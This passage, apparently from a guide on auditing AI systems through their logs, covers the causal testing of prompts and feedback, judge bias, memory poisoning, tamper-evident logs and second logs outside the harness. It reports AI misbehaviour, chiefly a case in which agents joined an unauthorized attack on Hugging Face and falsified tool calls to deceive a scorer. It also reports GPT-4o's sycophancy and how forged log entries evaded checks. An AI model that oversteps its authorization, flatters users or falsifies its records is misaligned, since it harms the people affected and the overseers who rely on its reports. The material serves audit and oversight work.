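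This is a sensible method, and a log alone could not have singled out three lines from a longer prompt. But xAI was investigating its own product, so its statement is not an external audit. In the passage about the ablations, xAI doesn't report how many runs it made, how often offensive replies appeared with and without each line, or whether it removed the lines separately or together. The last detail matters because one instruction can back up another, as with passages B and D.

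Another instruction may have played a part. Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had changed Grok's public instructions over the July 4 weekend to tell it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". That line isn't among the three that xAI blamed. An outside auditor would want to see results with and without it.

xAI also drew a broader conclusion. Its statement, as quoted in The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy*, called the cause "independent of the underlying language model". The company's head of legal affairs later told members of Congress that the incident had involved no change to the model's parameters or training data, according to the letter obtained by Jewish Insider. The lawmakers had asked why a reasonable observer shouldn't conclude that the posts reflected patterns in the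 training data and the model's weights.

The ablations don't answer that question. If the model stayed the same and the posts began after the update, the update is a good explanation of why they began that day. But the model may also have been a cause. None of the three instructions mentions Hitler or Jews, and a different model with the same instructions might have been rude to users without praising Hitler. To test this, an auditor would keep the old instructions and the original threads and replace only the model. xAI said it would publish Grok's new instructions, but this test requires the old ones and the model version that was running on July 8.

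## What do logs of feedback reveal?

A log of feedback can show who commented on an answer, what they wrote and what happened next, but not whether the feedback changed anything, because the system might have done the same without it. Where the feedback goes determines what the log should record.

| Feedback | What to log | What the log can prove |
|---|---|---|
| A critic or judge model assesses a draft during the run | Its complete prompt, comment and model version, and the drafts before and after | The generator received the comment, and the new draft does or doesn't follow it |
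| A user rates or corrects an answer | The user's words or rating, the exact answer, and what the system did next | The user approved or objected at that time |
| The system saves an output and retrieves it later | The run that wrote the entry, the sources in that run's prompt, and every later change and retrieval | The entry came from the system itself, and certain later runs received it |
| A developer trains the next model on ratings | The ratings, the datasets built from them, and the training runs that used those datasets | The developer used a rating to train a particular model |

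### Did the criticism cause the revision?

Suppose the benefits assistant has a critic, a language model that comments on each draft before the employee sees it. According to the log, the generator first wrote "12 weeks". The critic's comment was, "The 2026 policy grants 16 weeks. Use the current figure." The generator then wrote "16 weeks". This log doesn't establish that the criticism caused the correction, because the generator might have made the same correction if the software had only prompted it to try again.

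To find out, an auditor with rerun access replaces the criticism and keeps the first draft and the rest of the prompt fixed. The table gives invented results, with a fresh start for comparison.

| What the generator receives | "16 weeks" in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| The first draft and the logged criticism | 95 |
| The first draft and "Please check your draft and write it again" | 70 |
| The original prompt, without the draft | 20 |

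The content of the criticism raised the rate by only 0.25. By the formula for the probability of necessity, the chance that this content was necessary for the logged correction is between 0.26 (0.25 / 0.95) and 0.32 (0.30 / 0.95). So although the revision follows the criticism exactly, the generator would probably have corrected its answer without that content.

The auditor could also substitute a criticism from another run, as a placebo. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of small models that repeat a software call they have just seen fail, substituted the failure of a different call. The two calls shared most of their text, which made the comparison less clear, so an auditor should pick a criticism of something unrelated.

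### Do models respond to the content of feedback?

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) ran a similar test on a large scale. They took answers to 500 difficult questions and had a language model plant a mistake in each, in four different ways. In one example, the model removed the condition from a command to delete inactive user accounts, so the command would delete every account. Two models then tried to improve each answer, once with a simulated user's comment on the mistake and once without.

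Gemini 3 Flash, which had also planted the mistakes, fixed 95.6% of them with the comment and 86.3% without it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 77.9% with the comment and 42.7% without it. These rates imply that the comment was necessary for 10% to 14% of Gemini's fixes and 45% to 74% of Qwen's. In Gemini's log, the matching correction would nearly always follow a comment, but crediting the comment for it would usually be wrong.

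Comments from real conversations also raised the share of fixed answers, from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. These figures are less reliable, because the model that judged whether an answer was fixed agreed with human reviewers only a little more often than chance (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted mistakes).

The value of a criticism also depends on what the critic knows. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave five models several attempts at tasks requiring specialised knowledge. It counted how many of the initially failed requirements each model met in its best later attempt.

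| What the model received before trying again | Failed requirements fixed |
|---|---|
| Nothing, not even its earlier answers | 36.5% |
| Its earlier answers and the message that they had failed | 34.4% |
| Its earlier answers and comments from a critic that didn't know the grading criteria | 36.8% |
| Its earlier answers and comments from a critic that knew the criteria | 73.8% |

A log of the uninformed critic's feedback would contain many detailed comments followed by better answers, yet the models did just as well when they started afresh. An auditor therefore needs the critic's prompt as well as its comments. But good criticism can make a large difference. In a simulated shopping task, *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) measured an average gain of 7.54 points when a trained critic guided the second attempt, and 0.23 points without one.

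A log can show that a model didn't act on feedback. In Yen and colleagues' coding tasks, Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted an identical program in 48% of its revisions. In other cases the text changed but the fault remained. For example, GPT-5.2, playing an adviser on side jobs, was supposed to decline a question about whether AI makes painting irrelevant. After learning that it should have declined, it kept answering and changed only the side job it recommended. Claude Opus 5.5, which classified 842 revisions for the researchers, judged that 22% addressed none of the outstanding feedback.

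Models differ greatly in how well they use correct feedback. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet comments from another model that knew the right answers. On competition mathematics, even the best models stayed 15% to 25% below the accuracy they could have reached, despite having ten attempts. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on writing texts under strict rules, such as an exact word count, and used software to report every remaining violation. After up to eight revisions, average success ranged from 17.4% for a very small Qwen model to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks differ too much for these results to show that newer models have overcome the earlier problem in general.

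The 2026 experiments also tested whether a model responds to the content of feedback. The researchers kept a draft fixed and changed only the number of words that the feedback asked the model to add or remove. One Qwen model's median change in length was zero across requests ranging from removing 10 words to adding 20. A log of one such revision would show feedback followed by a new draft, but finding out that the requested number made no difference to the length required varying the request.

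An auditor should run these tests with the model that wrote the logged revision. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) found that larger critics wrote better comments, but these didn't reliably lead to better revisions because the benefit depended on the revising model.

### How far can an auditor trust a judge's verdict?

Many pipelines have a judge model that scores an answer or chooses between two drafts. A judge is biased if its verdict depends on something that shouldn't matter, such as which draft comes first. Since a judge may also change its verdict by chance, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, compared two rates:

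bias = share of verdicts that change when one cue changes − share that change when the same prompt is sent again

When the researchers swapped the two answers, each of the five judges from 2026 changed at most 6 more verdicts per 100 than expected by chance, compared with 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, two older judges. The newer judges still reacted to an emotional tone, and they often turned against the better answer when the researchers added padding or an invented citation to it. Some of these reactions may be reasonable, since the citations were fake and the emotional rewrites may also have made the answers less clear.

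Typed decision models are a new and much cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. The order of the answers still biased all eight that the researchers tested, and putting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

To check for such effects, an auditor needs the judge's complete prompt, which can then be rerun with the answers swapped or the suspicious cue removed. Getting the same verdict from the same prompt is weak evidence that the judge is unbiased. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found that Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave very consistent verdicts but strongly preferred answers in one position.

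The log should also identify the judge and the model that wrote the answer, because judges may favour models from their own family. A high score for a related model doesn't prove this bias, because the model's answer may really be better, a point made in the research that *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses.

Judges can also miss the correction that a user asked for. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected the cases in which a model fixed the planted mistake only when it had the user's comment. Their judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preferred the corrected answer in 80.9% of these cases when the small model had written both versions, but in only 54.6% when the larger model had. A judge's logged preference for the version written without feedback is therefore weak evidence that the feedback was useless.

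A user's rating is not a reliable measure of whether an answer is correct either. When the same researchers used a model to sort complaints from real conversations, it classified only 47.9% as ones that should apply to everyone who asked the same question. Others were personal preferences, such as wanting a pasta recipe to be vegan. If a log stores only a thumbs-down, an auditor can't tell whether the answer was false or just not what the user wanted. An employee might also give "12 weeks" a thumbs-up because they have never seen the 2026 policy.

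### When an answer comes back as a source

Suppose the benefits assistant saves "Employees get 12 weeks of parental leave" to the firm's document store as an answer to a common question. In a later run, the retriever finds this entry, the assistant gives the same answer, and the software saves a reworded version. When the next employee asks, the retriever returns passage B and both entries. Three texts now seem to agree on 12 weeks, and only passage A contradicts them.

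An auditor can detect the repetition from lineage data, which records where each entry came from. If each entry identifies the run that wrote it and the texts in that run's prompt, the auditor can trace both entries back to the first wrong answer and count them as one source. That answer may depend on passage B, which was in the first run's prompt, but passage A was there too, and the model may have taken the figure from its training data. Wang and colleagues call this kind of connection a candidate link, because content may have passed from one text to the other but the lineage data doesn't establish that it did.

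In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with teams of six agents that shared a memory. All the facts were fictional. When the memory contained a false claim and nothing that contradicted it, a model that had to answer from the memory alone repeated the claim in 97% to 99% of tests. This is unsurprising, since the model had no other source, but it means that one bad entry can affect every agent that reads it later.

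The researchers tried several rules for keeping false claims out. One rule required two independent sources and counted near-identical texts as a single source. It admitted 12% to 31% of the false claims, depending on the model, and only 5% to 13% of the true ones. A rule that admitted only claims from sources labelled as authoritative did better, but it could admit a reworded false claim that carried the label.

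Even a complete record of reads and writes showed only which entries an agent had retrieved, not which of them it was restating when it wrote a new claim. The researchers knew where the source material came from only because they had written the scenarios. In a real system, the agents would have to declare their sources, and the researchers found such declarations incomplete.

When *MemDoctor* (2026) introduced false values into a model's memory, failures rose by 68 percentage points if nothing else supported the right answer, but by only 10 points if other records or images did. Of the resulting wrong answers, 97% quoted the false record. The smaller rise when other evidence was available is a good reason to keep original documents and conversations alongside any text that a model writes about them. *EdgeMem* (2026), which traced 27 failures of memory systems, also warns that later stages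 can rarely recover what a model changed or left out when it wrote the memory.

Like any backup, the two saved entries may keep producing "12 weeks" after the firm deletes the 2023 policy. With lineage data, the firm can find all the entries that descend from the first wrong answer and test the effect of removing them together.

### What OpenAI learned from the GPT-4o update

User ratings can also change the model. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger or impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, describes how this may have happened.

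In reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals, which can cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like an answer. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and made changes intended to improve the use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It doesn't say what the primary signal measured. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

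Before the release, the model did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead with the release because of the positive signals from users. Those signals included thumbs-up ratings, so the trial could favour the same agreeable answers that the new reward signal encouraged.

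This explanation is plausible but does not establish causation. OpenAI could measure the effect of the ratings by retraining the model without the new signal, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the results, but it reports no such experiment. One comparison might not be enough, because the problem may have come from a combination of changes, and testing each combination would require another training run.

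Outsiders could see far less. They could notice the flattery and, if they had kept old answers, compare them with new ones. But OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance, and it later admitted that its release notes said too little about the changes. Late on Sunday, April 27, it also tried to reduce the flattery by changing ChatGPT's system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. It began restoring the old model the next day. Anyone comparing answers from before and after that Sunday night could have mistaken an effect of the new instructions for an effect of training.

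### Causes that lie in training

The log of one run can't show which ratings shaped the model, because training ended before the run began. The only trace of training in an ordinary log is the model's version, which identifies the trained model but not what it was trained on. Logging more runs of the same version doesn't help, since they all use the same weights. An auditor can delete a criticism from the prompt and run the model again, but this method can't remove a rating that was used in training.

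If the provider still offers both versions, an auditor can send the same prompts to each and measure the total effect of the update. In the GPT-4o case, such a test could have shown how much more the new model flattered users, but not how much of the increase came from the ratings, the memory changes or the newer data.

Ojewale and colleagues want organisations to record how they collected human feedback and which reward models (models that learn from it to score answers) they built, along with their datasets and training runs. Such records could rule out a set of ratings that the developer never used. If the developer did use the ratings, measuring their effect would still require training a model without them.

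## Can an outsider trust the log?

An outsider usually has to take the log on trust, because the software under investigation wrote it. Most logs come from the harness, the code that calls the model and its tools and passes messages between them. Every test described so far starts from a logged prompt or answer. If the prompt in the benefits assistant's log isn't the one the generator received, even 100 reruns will only measure the effect of the wrong text.

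A log can go wrong in three ways:

- **Someone changed it later.** After a complaint, an administrator replaces "12 weeks" with "16 weeks".
- **It omits something.** A critic objected to the draft, but the harness never logged the comment.
- **It was false when written.** The software dropped passage A to shorten the prompt, but the log lists the passage as delivered.

The standard protections only address changes made to log entries after they are written. To find omissions and false entries, an auditor needs another account of the run to compare with the log.

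### What a sealed log proves

Nian and colleagues rank log protection on four levels: none, append-only storage, hash chains and signatures. Append-only storage accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone delete or reorder old ones. An outsider still has to trust whoever runs the storage to enforce this.

In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it:

prevᵢ = H(entryᵢ₋₁)

If an administrator edits the generator's entry in the benefits assistant's log, the entry's hash changes and no longer matches the value stored in the feedback entry. But an administrator who controls the whole log can recompute all the later hashes. The chain then exposes the edit only if someone else has a copy of one of the original later hashes. Likewise, nobody can tell that the last ten entries are missing unless they have seen one of them.

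A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can compute from a log entry, and that anyone can check. It shows who vouches for the entry. If the firm holds the key, it can also sign a revised version of the entry.

The remedy is to give outsiders a hash before anyone has a reason to edit the log. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, do this with a public blockchain, a shared record that no single organisation can rewrite. Their software collects entries in batches of, say, 100. It hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the resulting hashes in pairs, and continues until one value M remains. For batch t it publishes

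R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_{t−1})

where ‖ means that the software joins the two values before hashing them. Each published value therefore depends on all the earlier batches. To check one entry out of 100, an auditor needs only that entry, a handful of hashes and the published values, so the firm can keep the other 99 entries confidential.

In tests on artificial workloads, the full system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and attempt to show different histories to different people, without false alarms. It added a median of 48 microseconds per entry, and publishing the hashes for 100,000 entries cost $2.30. The researchers acknowledge that a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler if both sides of a possible dispute agree on one in advance.

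So protecting log entries against later changes adds little overhead. But Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly do not aim to guarantee a complete log, because their software can only protect entries that reach it. It also can't guarantee that new entries are true once an attacker controls the machine. They deliberately leave the chain of thought out of the log, partly because model providers may forbid customers from logging it.

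Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) show the same limit with a simple experiment in *Hearsay*. They added a hash chain to the log of aider, an open-source coding assistant, and then made aider write false logs. In 14 runs it omitted the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs, because nobody had changed the logs after aider wrote them.

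An auditor who finds no approval in a log can't tell whether nobody gave one or nobody recorded it, as in Zhao and colleagues' example of the lost permission record. Nian and colleagues suggest that systems may need to log the start and end of every phase to distinguish the two, but they treat this as an open problem. A harness that skips the approval could also skip logging the start and end of that phase.

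### Logs that deployed software keeps

Dai and colleagues examined sixteen frameworks for building or running AI agents, all with public source code, and found that none keeps a log that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three keep an append-only log, one of them with a checksum, but the software itself writes the log. The other thirteen keep no such log.

A language model made these judgements from the source code and had to quote a file and line for each. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and also found no framework that met the standard. Human reviewers checked some of the study's other judgements about the frameworks, but none of these sixteen. The survey leaves out products whose source code isn't public, such as Claude Code.

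Logs can be incomplete even when nobody is being dishonest. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness for coding agents, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends three in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but it logs neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, it rejected at least one reply for this or a similar reason. The resulting logs look complete and orderly. Of 365 unaltered logs from five harnesses, 33 would mislead a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

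In 2025, Microsoft's Copilot could reportedly summarise a file without the customer's audit log recording that it had read the file. A firm using such a log to find out who had seen a confidential document could reach the wrong conclusion.

### Can a careful reader spot a false log?

Dai and colleagues tested whether an experienced reader would notice that something was wrong. They had five harnesses, including aider and SWE-agent, work on fourteen programming tasks. Each harness did every task twice with Claude Sonnet 5, making 140 runs. Three language models acted as examiners. Each received the log of one run, the failing test's output from before the run, and the final changes to the code. The examiners had to explain what the agent did and what the fault in the program was, and quote evidence for their answers.

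Claude Sonnet 5 identified the fault in 91% of runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 81% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 74%. With only the final code, none exceeded 17%. The fault was in the program that the agent had to repair, so these figures aren't comparable with those from the earlier fault-location benchmarks. Three models graded the answers by majority vote, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was also one of the examiners. Human reviewers who regraded a sample were stricter.

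The examiners were much worse at judging their evidence. The researchers counted a quotation as corroborated if it came from anything other than the agent's own words, such as a tool's output, which is generous because the harness also records tool outputs. Even so, only 69% of Claude's quotations, 48% of DeepSeek's and 41% of Gemini's met this standard. Based on the examiners' own labels, these shares were 18, 46 and 55 percentage points higher, respectively. Some quotations, including 15% of DeepSeek's, didn't appear in the material at all.

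The researchers then altered one item in each of 115 logs. They removed, added or changed a message, for example by turning a failed test into a passed one. They kept improving the alterations until a strong model that saw both versions side by side couldn't pick out the altered one more often than by chance. Each examiner judged the original and the altered version in separate sessions. Twenty people also took part. Three of them judged each log, and the majority decided.

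| Reader | Altered logs judged altered | Original logs judged altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Dai and colleagues consider Claude the best reader, although it missed half of the alterations. Gemini caught far more, but it also wrongly flagged two in five of the originals. The difference between the share of alterations caught and the share of originals wrongly flagged is almost the same for both models, so Gemini may simply have flagged more readily. An auditor able to investigate many false alarms might still prefer Gemini.

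Omissions were even harder to detect. When asked directly whether aider's logs were faithful, DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14 logs with a missing reply but 11 of the 14 honest ones. Claude rejected 7 of the 14 incomplete logs and 5 of the 13 honest ones. Both models did better on logs with an invented sentence, and Claude rejected all 14 of them. But when asked only what had happened in the run, Claude quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report every time. An auditor who doesn't ask whether a log is faithful may therefore repeat false statements from it.

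### A second log outside the harness

A harness has to send requests to the model, run programs and change files to get anything done. Dai and colleagues therefore kept a second log of these actions, written by a process that the harness doesn't control. A proxy recorded every request to the model and every reply. Other software recorded every program that started and every file that changed.

The researchers then compared the two logs in both directions:

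- Items in the second log but not in the harness's log are omissions.
- Items in the harness's log but not in the second log are inventions or changes.

Software makes this comparison, so the result doesn't depend on whether someone finds the log suspicious. Each log format needs a short rule for dividing the file into items, and exceptions for text the harness legitimately adds, such as an error message to the model.

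Two tests resemble a real audit most closely, because the software checked one log at a time without access to the unaltered version. In the test with GPT-5.5, the researchers had also set all the rules and exceptions before the first run.

| Model in the runs | Inventions found | Changes found | Omissions found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38 of 43 | 28 of 28 | 43 of 44 | 109 of 115 |
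| GPT-5.5 | 19 of 19 | 16 of 17 | 29 of 30 | 64 of 66 |

The GPT-5.5 runs also give the better measure of false alarms, because the researchers wrote some of the exceptions for the DeepSeek runs after seeing the logs. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the check for inventions and changes flagged none of the 84 unaltered logs. The check for omissions flagged 15, but SWE-agent had in fact dropped tool calls from each of them. In the DeepSeek runs, the software flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered logs when it used only the exceptions named beforehand, and one when it used them all. A firm that adopts this method for a new log format will probably also need to add exceptions after seeing some logs.

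The researchers tested whether a determined forger could evade the checks by giving a language model the rules, the exceptions and the second log, and asking it to insert fabrications that the software would miss. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the same log succeeded, because the software checked only whether the model had ever written that sentence. A stricter version, which matches each genuine sentence only once, stopped all 50 attempts in a second round but also flagged 2 of 21 genuine logs from one harness.

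The method assumes that the harness can't write to the second log or reach the model by another route. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers enforced this by blocking every network connection except the one through the proxy. The method also assumes that the operator, meaning whoever runs the machines, is honest, because an operator who controls both logs could make them agree. For the benefits assistant, the operator is the firm, so an outside auditor who doubts the firm would need a copy that the firm can't change.

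The model's provider may have such a copy. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored version of all 708 model calls in the GPT-5.5 runs, and every one matched the second log exactly, though they tested this with only one provider. If a provider keeps no copy, or won't release it, the comparison can still expose a faulty harness but not a dishonest operator.

A harness could also give the model false results. In 14 runs, the researchers had the harness change any failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the log. The record of the model's messages then contained the same falsehood as the harness's log. But the second log had stored the number that every program returns when it finishes to indicate whether it succeeded. This number exposed the false results in all 11 runs in which a test failed, with no false alarms in 14 honest runs.

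Some gaps remain. The harness never sends the last tool output of a run back to the model, so for that output the second log holds only the program's success number, not its text. The check for inventions doesn't cover the prompts the harness writes. An outsider can use the second log to confirm that the model wrote "all tests pass", but not that the tests passed. The experiments covered programming tasks of at most seven minutes on machines the researchers operated, so the results may not carry over to long runs in a company.

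The method should suit RAG pipelines fairly well. Naveed and colleagues already used a proxy as their main log. Adding one beside an existing log would show whether passage A was in the prompt. It would reveal less about earlier stages, since a proxy can't record a search that runs inside the application.

### Did the named model write the text?

A matching copy from the provider confirms the logged text but not which model wrote it. The model name in the log is the provider's claim, and a provider could save money by answering some requests with a smaller or compressed model. An auditor's options for dealing with this depend on who has the weights.

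If the weights are public and the run used temperature zero, the auditor can give the model the logged prompt and answer and check whether each logged token is the one the model ranks highest. The model can process the whole answer at once, so this is much faster than generating it again. Rounding can cause a few mismatches between close candidates, but many mismatches, or a token to which the model assigns a very low probability, suggest that a different model produced the answer. The reproducible systems that Qi and colleagues and Qin and colleagues published in 2026 would remove most of this ambiguity if the original run used one of them. At a higher temperature, the auditor also needs the random numbers from the run.

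If a hosted model's weights are secret, the auditor can only compare its outputs with those of a trusted copy. Suppose the trusted copy answers "12 weeks" in 80 of 100 runs on the benefits assistant's prompt, and a service that claims to offer the same model gives that answer in 55 of 100. The difference is 0.25 with a standard error of about 0.06, so chance is unlikely to explain it, but a hidden system prompt or a different setting could. The test also covers only what the service runs today, which may differ from what it ran on the day of the disputed answer. The only trusted copy may also belong to the provider under suspicion.

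Another option is to use special processors that can sign a statement about the software they have loaded. That statement could include a hash of the model's weights. This works only if the provider set it up before the run, and the auditor has to trust the processor's manufacturer.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, an outside team had to work with logs that the agents under investigation had partly falsified. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, many of which were impossible to solve as intended. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages on a shared board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

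OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, an organisation that studies the risks of AI systems, and one researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Their report, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, is unusually open about the terms:

| | Terms of the investigation |
|---|---|
| Time | Six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits |
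| Material | About 1,300 transcripts with the raw chain of thought, more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Scope | Seven agreed questions about June 26 to July 13 |
| Excluded | How the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation worked |
| Redactions | OpenAI could remove any non-public information |
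| Money | No payment, but free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 |

The team therefore had access to both the logs and the reasoning, which outsiders rarely get. But it couldn't rerun the model behind about 95% of the agents, an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated. This meant the team couldn't test whether that model would still have joined the attack without the message board or with a changed instruction.

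#### Was the material complete?

The investigators could check the transcripts against the message board, as they could against a second log. On their second visit, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They drew 100 messages from the board at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to transcripts in the set. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the set covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

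OpenAI supplied a much broader set for the third visit. This time, the investigators traced 93 of 100 messages to the action that produced them and another six to a likely author. They estimate that the final set contains a little over 90% of the activity on the board in the week of the attack. Without this check, they might have treated less than half of the evidence as a complete record of the incident.

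OpenAI supplied both the transcripts and the copy of the board, so the check would not expose something missing from both. The investigators had one source that OpenAI didn't control, Hugging Face's account of the attack, which agrees with the transcripts that the agents lost access on July 13.

#### How many transcripts were false?

Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, or roughly 7%. In these calls, the transcript did not match what the agent had done. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests. The agents' written reasoning suggests that they wanted to deceive an automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts.

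The true number of cases is probably higher than 96, because the automated search missed at least one transcript that the investigators knew to be falsified, and skilful falsification would be hard to find. The investigators found no sign that agents had rewritten earlier parts of a transcript, but they can't rule it out. A hash chain would not have revealed the 96 cases, since the transcripts were already false when the system stored them. A second log that the agents couldn't tamper with could have revealed them.

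#### An AI model as investigator

The three investigators couldn't read all 1,300 transcripts in six days because many ran to millions of tokens. They gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and checked selected passages themselves. The model produced well over a thousand pages. It overlooked a large amount of data for one chart and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Its first search for deception also missed the falsified tool calls, which the team discovered only on the third visit.

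GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. It described one malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the agent had disguised the change as harmless. About 5% of the agents in the incident also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but aren't confident they would have detected any. *Hearsay* gives further reason for caution, since its model examiners missed many alterations and overrated their own evidence.

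#### Conclusions from actions and from reasoning

The investigators could establish much of what happened from actions and messages, including the order of events, the number of agents involved and how they divided the work. These findings don't depend on the chain of thought, although it often made an agent's actions easier to understand.

The team's conclusions about motives depend much more on the reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol classified 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 had expressed interest in learning about the scorer or gaining access to it. It classified this as the main motive for about 60 of the 100, and finding solutions or other agents' transcripts as the main motive for about 30. The team didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. Agents also discussed the scorer at length in messages on the board, so the reasoning wasn't the only evidence.

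The reasoning was more important for establishing what the agents knew. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", which shows that it had recognised the limits of its task. Its actions alone might have suggested that it had misunderstood the instructions. The transcripts show that no agent tried to alert a human, but only the reasoning shows that three to six considered it.

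An agent willing to falsify its actions might also write misleading reasoning. The investigators searched for agents that planned to manipulate their chain of thought to fool the scorer and found none. This is somewhat reassuring, but the search relied on GPT-5.6 Sol and on the same text such an agent would have manipulated.

#### Was the investigation independent?

Critics argue that the report can't be called independent because the team was too small, the scope was too narrow, and OpenAI had too much control over redactions and future access. They also object that a model involved in the incident analysed the evidence. In OpenAI's favour, it invited the investigators back twice when they said the material was incomplete, and it provided most of what they asked for.

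The private version of the report contained more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, and the investigators had to paraphrase others. They state that, except where the report says otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions. Readers can't verify this because they can't compare the two versions.

The investigators also worried that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They write that this worry affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. An outside team that needs a company's goodwill to see the next set of logs has a reason to be careful about what it writes about the current one.

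## What can stay hidden inside a generation stage?

Even a complete and accurate log shows only a generation stage's prompt and answer. An auditor can rerun the stage to measure how the answer depends on the prompt, but different processes inside the model can produce the same dependence. Testing more prompts can rule out some of these processes. A firm can also split the stage into smaller ones and log the text passed between them, although language models can work out a fair amount without writing it down.

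### Two generators with the same answers

Let x be the complete prompt in the log, r the hidden chain of thought and y the answer. In a rerun, the auditor sets the prompt, which statisticians write as do(x), and counts the answers. The count estimates the left side of this equation:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_r P(r | x) × P(y | x, r)

On the right, P(r | x) is the probability that the model writes the chain of thought r after reading the prompt x, and P(y | x, r) is the probability that it then gives the answer y. The sum covers every chain of thought the model might write. Reruns measure only the total, and many combinations of the two factors give the same total.

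Suppose, to keep things simple, that the chain of thought either compares the years of the two leave policies or ignores them. Here are two invented generators:

| | Generator 1 | Generator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the years | 25% of runs | 80% of runs |
| Answers "12 weeks" after comparing them | 20% | 75% |
| Answers "12 weeks" after ignoring them | 100% | 100% |
| Answers "12 weeks" overall | 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 1 = 80% | 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 1 = 80% |

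If both generators also answer "12 weeks" in 10% of runs without passage B, the passage has a total effect of 0.70 on each, as in the earlier test. But the firm should repair them differently. Generator 1 usually ignores the years and is usually right when it compares them, so an instruction to compare them could cut its wrong answers to about 20%. Generator 2 already compares the years in most runs but then misjudges which policy applies, so the same instruction would cut its wrong answers only to about 75%.

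The auditor could use that instruction as a test if it changes only how often the model compares the years. If it also changes how the model judges them, either generator could produce a result of 20%. The auditor has to make some assumption of this kind, because each prompt provides one measured rate and leaves three unknown (the first three in the table). More runs don't change this, and a new prompt adds three more unknown rates.

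### Three explanations for "12 weeks"

Suppose the auditor wants to know why the generator prefers passage B to passage A. Passage B comes later in the prompt, its wording is closer to the question, and its figure costs the employer less. Any of these could explain the preference. Two reruns can separate them, provided that one preference is strong enough to decide the answer:

| Prompt | Generator prefers the later policy | Generator prefers B's wording | Generator prefers the cheaper figure |
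|---|---|---|---|
| As logged | 12 weeks | 12 weeks | 12 weeks |
| A and B change places | 16 weeks | 12 weeks | 12 weeks |
| A and B stay in place but exchange figures | 16 weeks | 16 weeks | 12 weeks |

Real results will usually be less clear. If moving passage B lowers the rate of "12 weeks" from 80% to 50%, its position explains part of the preference, and the auditor has to look for what explains the rest.

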